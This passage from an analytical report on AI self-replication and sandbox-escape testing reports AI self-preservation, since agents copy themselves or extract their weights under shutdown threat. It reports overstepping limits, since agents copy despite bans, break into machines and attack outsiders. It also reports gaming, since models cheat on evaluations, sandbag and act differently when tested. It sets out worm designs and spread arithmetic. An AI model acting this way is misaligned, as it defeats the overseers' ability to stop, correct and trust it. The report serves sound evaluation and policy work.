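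The tests also differed in difficulty. The companies' tests involved a cloud account or a cryptocurrency wallet, while Fudan used a simplified login service on its own network and supplied the password. Fudan's test was harder in some respects, since it required models to copy themselves, while OpenAI and DeepMind had models install Mistral-7B, an existing open-weight model. The results therefore do not show that either side measured wrongly.

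The project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, presents the result as evidence that AI has crossed a "red line". It quotes a 2023 statement, signed by prominent AI researchers, that opposes AI systems that can copy themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. In the main experiment, however, a person ordered the copy and supplied access to the computer. The experiment shows that the agents could do the technical work of making the copy, which is an important part of crossing that line but not all of it.

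The website also describes a copy that made another copy. Pan has since reported experiments in which models, after some prompting, broke into remote computers and copied themselves there to get more resources.

### Copying after a break-in

Unlike Fudan's agents, which started with a login, Palisade's had to steal one. Air and colleagues ran most of these tests with two containers on one server, connected by an isolated network. One container held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single planted weakness. By exploiting the weakness, the agent could find login details for that second container.

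A single prompt named the target but not its weakness, and told the agent to break in, take the login details and install a full copy of a model with its harness. Agents running on open-weight models handed the installation to a second agent, so that neither ran out of space in its prompt. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered a request.

| Model | Released | Weights it installed | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate with refusals |
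|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
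| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Not given | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Not given | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The best rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. Almost all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run but transferred the weights in only 8 of 36. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs and often started the model, but it received an answer from the model in only 6. Against these easy targets, the newer model was better mainly at installing and running software, a skill that developers improve because customers want it.

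The open-weight models failed at other steps. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but the second agent started in only 15 of those. That agent found the model's files in 12 runs and copied them in 9, and all 9 copies worked. Air and colleagues did not adapt the harness to any particular model, so a better harness might prevent many of these failures without any change to the weights.

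Palisade's published success rates exclude refusals, which is appropriate for measuring capability but affects how the models compare. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33% of the runs they did not refuse, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half its runs and Qwen3.6-27B fewer than a fifth. Refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its runs against the original target, none against another and 78% in the last group of tests. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

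Copies could make more copies. The team saved the state of a successful copy and used it as the attacker in the next test, against a target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 9% in the second round and 6% in the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on one rented machine and copied itself in turn to three others, in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy received the original prompt and attacked the next machine. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention until the researchers ended it. This single demonstration proves that such a chain is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed.

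Palisade's targets were much easier to attack than most real systems. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agent had the target's name, and the target had a suitable GPU and enough disk space. Air and colleagues expect finding machines that meet these conditions to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts found the results less dramatic than they sounded, because researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at vulnerable systems. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade also released a public simulator of a worst-case spread.

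### When the copy is a different model

The 81% rate measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working Qwen agent, not a copy of itself. Claude had no access to its own weights, so Palisade stored the weights of Qwen3.5-122B and a harness for them on the agent's machine. When GPT-5.4 succeeded, it also produced a Qwen agent. Of the models Palisade tested, only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense.

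A copy of Opus 4.6 would presumably be as capable as the original, with an 81% chance of succeeding against a similar target. The agents it installed in this experiment would have Qwen's ability instead, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against the first target in only 19% of the runs it accepted. Opus 4.6 could install many such agents itself, but they would be less able than Opus 4.6 to install more.

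Tests with a stand-in model are still useful because they measure skills an agent would need to install Claude's weights if it could access them and had enough hardware. An agent trying to keep a task going might not need an identical copy of itself. It could install a weaker model and give it the original's instructions and notes, and the task would continue after the developer shut down the original.

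A standard therefore has to specify what a copy must share with the original to count as self-replication. A definition that requires the agent's own weights excludes the 81% result and any agent that hands its task to another model. If any working agent counts, the definition covers much ordinary work, because engineers already ask coding agents to install open-weight models. Checking whether the operator had authorised the new agent and could shut it down would separate these cases better than checking whether the weights are the same.

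### A worm built around an open-weight model

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, exploited a weakness its makers had chosen in advance, and installing the available update stopped it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that instead uses a language model to plan a new attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, withheld the code and many details of the design.

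Palisade used general-purpose harnesses, whereas the Toronto group wrote one specifically for a worm. This harness divides the work into stages, from finding machines to launching a copy, and gives the model reference material on security weaknesses as needed. The model is an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated such models. In their view, the models lacked technical knowledge more than the ability to make decisions, and a harness can supply that knowledge.

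The team released the worm on one machine in an isolated network that imitated a company's. The network had 33 other machines, which ran Linux or Windows or stood in for connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as outdated software or a default password, and none had active defences. The worm's task was to take over as many machines as possible without human help. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

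On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and launched copies on 20.4 (62%). The longest chains reached seven generations. The researchers counted a copy as launched only if direct checks of the machine confirmed it. They could not rely on the worm's own records because it sometimes rewrote its code, without being told to, to get past a local security control.

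Single attempts were much less reliable. The worm obtained administrator rights in 44% of them, and in most failures it targeted the right weakness but its attack code was faulty. It still reached most of the network because other copies tried again. The researchers had given it special tools for the installation because it kept making mistakes when setting up the software without them. With these tools, it launched a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

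The worm could also exploit weaknesses disclosed after its model was trained. It was given public information about weaknesses disclosed in April and May 2026 on three additional machines, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An open-weight model's training date is therefore a poor guide to which weaknesses an agent can exploit.

In the main runs, the worm copied its harness but not a model. The team had only 30 GPUs for its simulated networks, so every copy sent its requests to a shared group of them. In a separate test, the worm also had to install the model, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The design allows for both kinds of copy, because infected machines without a GPU use a model running on another infected machine. The main runs do not measure how quickly the worm would spread if it first had to capture the hardware for its own model.

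The density of weaknesses in the test network is a larger limitation. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and security software may notice an intruder. Guan and colleagues say they tested whether the worm could exploit realistic weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones or avoid detection.

### Copying that nobody requested

A criminal who wants to release a worm needs a model capable of copying itself, whether or not it would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from an agent that replicates on its own initiative. To assess the second threat, researchers also have to measure the model's propensity to replicate unprompted.

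In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents a task in which copying would help but did not tell them to copy. They tested 21 models on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing groups of containers. In one scenario, the agent had to keep an online service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. It had permission to use a standard command that added copies of its own service. The researchers planted no security weakness.

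A replication counted as successful if at least one new copy started, and the task as complete if at least three copies were running and the service had recovered. Almost any competent agent would replicate under these conditions, so the researchers also counted the unnecessary copies. Their overuse rate is the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required:

overuse rate = trials with more copies than required ÷ all trials

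Each model had ten trials. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Trials with at least one copy | Overuse rate | Copies in all ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, without it | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |

A test that only checked whether a model had replicated would not distinguish Claude Sonnet 4 from Qwen2.5-72B. Claude made two copies per trial on average and never too many, while Qwen made more than three times as many in total. GPT-4o's results show why the number of copies matters as well as the overuse rate. All its surplus copies came from one trial, and the nine normal runs would have given an operator no warning of it.

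Zhang and colleagues combine these measures in a risk score, which multiplies the replication rate by an average of the overuse rate and an adjusted count of copies. They report that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. "Uncontrolled" is a strong word for the load-balancing results. The agents started too many copies of a service, but they did so with a command that the cluster's operator had given them, and the operator could presumably remove the copies the same way. Claude and GPT-4o also had no access to their own weights, so they could not have put them in the new containers.

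In a more troubling variation of the test, the researchers forbade four models to use the cluster's resources but still asked them to keep the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial despite the ban, and Qwen3-32B did so in 90%. The instructions conflicted, so an agent had to break one of them or stop and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 4's overuse rate still remained at zero because the measure counts surplus copies, not forbidden ones, so a test for a standard would have to count both.

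None of the four models made copies more often when the instructions contained a shutdown threat than in the ordinary task. The team built a second scenario around keeping a service running under threat of termination. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same laboratory's wider testing programme, adds a scenario with persistent termination threats. The programme now includes newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

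In other experiments, agents have copied themselves without being asked when they faced a threat. In one of Fudan's additional scenarios, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another device. Pan and colleagues report that this happened but not how often, so the result doesn't provide a rate for the baseline that Mallah wanted NIST to adopt.

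Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment, led by Ryan Greenblatt, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then extracted its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The difference shows how much the result depends on the information the model is given about its situation. Air and colleagues also note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations up to 2025, even as the models' measured skills improved.

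The table separates capability results from propensity results.

| Experiment | Capability result | Propensity result |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, AISI | From under 5% to over 60% on simplified tasks, 2023 to mid-2025 | No spontaneous attempts seen up to 2025 |
| Fudan, Pan and colleagues | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, with access supplied | Copying under threat of shutdown occurred; no rate given here |
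| Palisade, Air and colleagues | Up to 33% for models installing their own weights, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen's | Not measured |
| AI-driven worm, Guan and colleagues | Copies of the harness on 62% of machines; 68.8% success when the model had to be installed too | Not measured |
| Agent Matrix, Zhang and colleagues | Not tested on instruction | Surplus copies in 0% to 100% of load-balancing trials, depending on the model |
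| Claude 3 Opus experiment of 2024 | Not measured | Weights extracted in 35% to 80% of trials after special training, 0.5% in the control group |

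## How far copies could spread and what would stop them

Palisade's researchers stopped the chain after three new copies. How far a similar chain could go outside a laboratory depends on how fast copies multiply, how fast defenders remove them and how many machines can run a copy. Hardware is the tightest limit today. The agents that spread most reliably in tests needed data-centre chips, and no model small enough to run on cheap home devices has completed the whole replication process on such devices.

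### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose each copy makes new ones at a rate *b*, and defenders find and remove copies at a rate *d*. If the process starts with N₀ copies, the expected number after a time *t* is:

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

Palisade's public simulator simulates repeated copying, using the times and success rates from Palisade's experiments. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 simulated hours, with an unlimited supply of targets. If it started from one copy and no copies were removed, *b* = ln(13,000) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.79 per hour. The number of copies then doubles every ln(2) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.88 hours, or about 53 minutes. At that rate, there would be 169 million copies after another 12 hours, so the assumption of unlimited targets could not hold for long.

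The figure also seems to be calculated as if every copy were as capable as Opus. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Sixteen 45-minute rounds with an 81% success rate would give almost the same total (1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000). But the copies were Qwen agents, which succeeded only 19% of the time. At that rate, 16 rounds would produce about 65 copies, even if the original Opus agent kept installing more.

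The table shows how the 12-hour total changes with other assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 13,000 |
| Defenders find half of the copies within ten days | 12,600 |
| Removal is half as fast as copying | 114 |
| Removal is as fast as copying | 1 |
| Only 1,000 machines are suitable | 930 |
| The copies have Qwen's success rate | 65 |

If defenders remove copies as fast as new ones are made, the expected number of copies stays constant. At the simulated copying speed, this would require them to find the average copy within 76 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Detection that slow would barely reduce the number of copies in the first 12 hours.

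The formula gives an average, and a small outbreak can die out by chance. If copying is faster than removal, the probability of this is (d/b) raised to the power N₀. When removal is half as fast as copying, an outbreak that starts with one copy has a one-in-two chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has a chance below one in a thousand. Defenders therefore gain most by acting while there are few copies.

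Copies also run out of machines. If only *K* machines are suitable, a growing share of them already hold a copy, and a common way to model this is to multiply the copying rate by the share that is still free:

change in N per hour = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

The number of copies then levels off at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). If the removal rate is half the copying rate, half of the suitable machines would end up with a copy. This assumes that a copy can return to a machine that defenders have cleaned. If defenders also close the flaw that let it in, *K* falls.

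### What limits the spread

Qwen3.5-122B needs two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few servers on the internet have such chips, which keeps *K* small for now. But Qwen3.6-27B, which completed the three-copy chain, needs only one such GPU. Air and colleagues add that, by a threshold the research group Epoch AI uses, this model is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards.

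A model can also run without a GPU. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running one of Google's open-weight models on an old storage server that cost less than $300. Counting machines like this raises *K* but lowers *b*, because a slow model takes longer on each step.

The weights also have to reach the new machine. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Copying them takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but would take 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Gemma 4 26B, the model on Findley's server, needs 17 gigabytes of storage, according to InfoQ's *Google Released Gemma 4 with a Focus on Local-First, On-Device AI Inference* (2026), and would take just under two hours over the same home connection. A new copy could instead download its weights from a public site, as some of Palisade's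 agents did.

Transfers of this size are visible to anyone who monitors the network. Air and colleagues list other signs defenders could look for, such as network scanning, unusual GPU use and new programs for running models. They say detection may still be difficult because their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, and because companies that work with AI move and start up large models every day.

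Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks the tests made spreading look too easy. He told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports. He thinks even a medium level of monitoring in a real company could make the outcome far less frightening.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no defences, but argue that the barriers to replication are "not fixed", because small models are improving quickly, capable models are shrinking and more servers have GPUs. This is a good reply on hardware and a partial one on noise, since smaller weights produce less traffic, but it doesn't address O'Reilly's point about monitored networks. None of the replication experiments tested agents against active defenders, so *d* is the most uncertain number in the formula.

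Cost matters mainly to an agent that rents its machines. Renting two GPUs to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour, so 13,000 copies would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour. An agent that breaks into machines doesn't pay rent, but the owners may notice that someone else is using their most expensive chips.

Patching reduces the number of machines that copies can spread to. But closing a flaw protects a machine from an adaptive worm like the one Guan and colleagues built only if the machine has no other flaw that the model can exploit.

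### Anthropic's test on home devices

Unlike data centres, home devices each have little memory and computing power, but there are millions of them, many with poor security. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on such devices. The study, which Anthropic published on 12 October, tested parts of the process separately.

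The part on real home devices showed only that a model can run on them. The team split Gemma 4 26B across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because one box had too little memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than four minutes. Splitting a model also makes the copy fragile. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online at once only 46% of the time.

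The test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on these machines, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one it reached. Because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, this was not self-replication in the strict sense, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

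La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 broke in easily through a debugging port that required no login, and that the researchers call their result an upper bound on real-world success. However, Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* notes that some boxes in Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, left the factory with this kind of port open.

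A separate test measured whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. It got a model running on eight of nine hardware types, from hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. Centrum.cz reports that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. Copies could therefore get better at spreading without any change to their weights.

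Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Palisade's chain used a model of this size. The two results need not conflict, because installing a model is harder on an Android box than on the machines in Palisade's chain, which all had data-centre GPUs that can run a model with standard software.

Anthropic forecasts that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many general benchmarks, so a small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still fail the replication test. Passing that test would not show that the model could break into a password-protected device. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models,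 said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected serious concern to begin in the summer of 2027.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied botnets (networks of hijacked devices) for years, also expects self-replicating models to appear. But he told Engadget that Anthropic had not shown "in a compelling way" that AI can take over the work of adapting malware to new devices. The hardware test is evidence that a model can adapt the installation, but not that it can adapt the break-in, which was the same every time in the spreading test.

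Even a successful replicator would be slow on these devices. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma 4 26B, according to Tom's Hardware. A network as large as Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, each using 15 devices, but their combined output would match that of only about 40 data-centre GPUs.

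Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up models on two million devices would take 6,300 years of agents' work. Less time than that would pass, because the copies would work at the same time. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take Gemma between seven weeks and three and a half months if every attempt succeeded and each copy set up one other at a time. Finding targets, failed attempts and removal of copies would add to this.

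### Shutting down copies in several places

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, predicts in Futurism's report that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. A large number of copies does not by itself make shutdown impossible, but shutdown is difficult because no single organisation controls all the machines, and whoever is legally responsible for the copies may have no access to them.

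The four machines in Palisade's chain were in four countries and belonged to three cloud companies. Palisade had rented all of them and could end the experiment itself. If an agent had broken into strangers' machines in the same places, someone would have had to trace each copy and persuade a different owner or host to act.

| Who could act | What they can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
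| Cloud hosts | Switch off a rented machine | They must first tell the copy apart from customers' ordinary AI work |
| Internet providers | Quarantine an infected home | They reach only their own subscribers, and the device stays vulnerable |
| Sites that distribute weights | Remove the files or refuse requests | Existing copies already have the weights and can pass them on |
| Device manufacturers | Close open ports, require strong passwords and send updates | Devices already in homes may never receive an update |
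| Police | Seize machines and arrest whoever released a worm | Their powers generally end at the border, and an arrest does not stop running copies |

Any copies that defenders miss keep multiplying. If defenders removed 99% of the 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulation, the other 130 would restore the total in less than six hours. If a quarter of the copies were in a country that did nothing, those copies would restore the total in two doublings. Hosts in different countries therefore need to act at nearly the same time, and to fix the flaws as they remove the copies.

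Defenders have more time if copies spread slowly. Anthropic's main example, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, is the Mirai botnet, which took over home routers and cameras in 2016. Where internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% where customers received no notice. Assuming a constant rate of decline, the number of infections under quarantine halved about every four days.

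Growth stops when removal halves the number of copies as quickly as copying would double it. If copies doubled once per set-up, Gemma 4 26B would take three to six days to double on the TV boxes, so quarantine at Mirai's rate could roughly match its growth. Qwen3.5-9B would take only one to two days, so the same quarantine would be too slow.

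## What a test result can support in a standard

A standard needs a test that different laboratories can repeat and whose result justifies the requirement attached to it. Current tests can provide good evidence that an agent is able to escape a sandbox or replicate itself. They provide much weaker evidence of how often it will do so in use, or that it cannot do so at all. NIST and the ITU are working on evaluation methods, but neither has published a validated test for either risk.

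### What a count of failures can establish

A small test can easily miss a rare event. If every run has the same chance *p* of an escape, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an escape | The true rate could still be as high as |
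|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, each model attempted each task five times. A model that failed a hard task all five times could still have had up to a 45% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. Pooling the five hardest tasks gives 25 failed runs and lowers that limit to 11%, but this assumes the tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, the model's chance of solving one of them could be higher than 11%.

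Chance also affects whether two laboratories agree. Suppose a standard allowed at most three escapes in 100 scenarios, and a model had a true rate of 3.1%, the share of scenarios in which Claude Mythos 5.2 used something from outside its sandbox in an Anthropic test. The model would pass about 62% of the time, and two laboratories would reach opposite results nearly half the time. Anthropic's test had more than 1,800 scenarios, which reduces the margin of error to about 0.8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5, at 39%, but not from Opus 5.5, at 3.3%.

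Even this margin is probably too narrow, because it treats the scenarios as independent. In Siren, a separate but very similar Anthropic test, about 1,700 scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox, and a model that finds one opening tempting may use it in many of them. Statisticians correct for this as follows:

effective number of scenarios = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of scenarios per sandbox and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a sandbox, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were only 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones.

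### Why deployment differs from the test

An event with a low rate per scenario can still be likely across many scenarios. At a rate of 3.1%, the chance of at least one event in 100 independent scenarios is 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%.

Real uses of an agent are not independent, since many people run the same model in the same harness and the same kind of container. In an extreme case, 3.1% of operators might have a set-up that the agent escapes every time, while the others have no escapes at all. An operator running 100 tasks would then have a 3.1% chance of any escape, instead of the 96% chance if escapes were independent, but each operator with the vulnerable set-up would have 100 escapes. The average is 3.1 escapes per operator in both cases, so a regulator cannot tell from the average which pattern applies. Agents can also affect each other's chances of escape, as OpenAI's did when they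 shared stolen logins.

Test conditions also change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the UK institute's hacking tests in July but no longer is. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, but that rate applies only to the July set-up, because the same model could not have reached them without internet access.

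Most of the scenarios behind the 3.1% figure could be solved only by escaping, so the rate for ordinary tasks should be lower. But agents carry out many tasks. Even at a thousandth of that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 31 events a day.

Developers can look for rare failures directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to change tasks, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. The auditors found models trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. This shows that the failure can happen but not how often, because the auditors pick the situations most likely to cause it.

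### Planted weaknesses and explicit instructions

Planting weaknesses makes a test repeatable, because every laboratory can build the same flaw into the same container. However, the result applies only to agents that have such a flaw within reach. It cannot show that a particular product's sandbox is safe, since the sandbox may have no such flaw or a worse one. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through flaws that were not on any list of known weaknesses. A standard can use such test results to justify a design requirement, such as a second barrier of a different kind, but not to certify that an escape is unlikely.

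Explicit instructions make a failure easier to interpret. If a tester tells an agent to escape or copy itself and it tries but fails, the tester can at least rule out that the agent had some other goal. But because the agent was told to act, the test can't show its propensity to try without being told.

Testers cannot fill that gap by asking a model what it would do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the exercise in which it had attacked real people. It often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other developers.

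### Too little effort and too few harnesses

A low score may reflect the tester's effort more than the model's ability. The replication experiments at Fudan, for example, found an ability that earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not shown, although the tasks also differed. A model may also hold back during a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers both the possibility that a person instructs the model to underperform and the possibility that the model chooses to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

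Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires technically rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment.

A standard could use the test results to set the size of such a margin. In SandboxEscapeBench, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, a standard could base its requirements on the score projected for ten times that budget. This projection would not work for tasks in which a model fails completely up to some point and then succeeds.

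When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and instructions of its products, it found that the harness also affects the result. A result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness, instructions and sandbox, and another laboratory needs all four to repeat it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent tests from its guide for outside evaluators because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration.

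*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI at NIST, suggests standardising what an agent may use in each benchmark. This would make models easier to compare, but the standard set-up would differ from that of most products. A buyer needs to know how the product behaves in its own harness, so a standard may have to require tests in both set-ups.

### Leaked tasks and cheating

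If a test's tasks and answers have entered a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Public benchmarks are the most exposed to this problem, but they are also the easiest for other laboratories to repeat. An agent with internet access can also look for the answers during the test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 searched online for the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and tried to decrypt the test's data.

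Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records for successes that came from cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, agents had found answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of the records. In an internal test of whether agents could exploit particular software weaknesses, agents had succeeded by simply crashing the server in at least 4.8% of the records.

Attempts are more common than successes. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI reports that all five models it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the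 time. The institute's staff read the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, which not every laboratory will have time to do.

Cheating on an escape test can raise an agent's capability score even if the agent lacks the capability. But some of the cheating consisted of attacks on the computer hosting the agent, which were attempts to cross a boundary without being asked to. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. A laboratory that discards such runs as invalid loses some of its best evidence of propensity.

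### Models that suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may do what it thinks the tester wants. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), which summarises UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not show how often the model believed that it was, or whether the suspicion changed its behaviour.

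Anthropic has tried to measure that link with tools that read a model's internal state. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Claude Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much.

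Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test in 2025, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was.

OpenAI found the opposite with a test of whether agents respect warnings. It compared six models' test results with similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did better in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

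How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they suspected they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting planted instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning would be the correct response in that kind of test.

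The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, although there were only six models and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. A standard could therefore use such a test to compare models or to check whether a new version is worse than the last, but not to estimate the failure rate in real use.

A fixed correction would not remove this error, because its size and direction depend on the model and the test. OpenAI also warns that scenarios that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Harmonised standards take so long to gain legal recognition that scenarios written into one would probably be obsolete before it took legal effect.

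Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model suspects a simulation. In the copies of the July exercise, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment if the model suspects it is being tested. According to the LessWrong post, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of testing that Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

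### What official bodies offer as method

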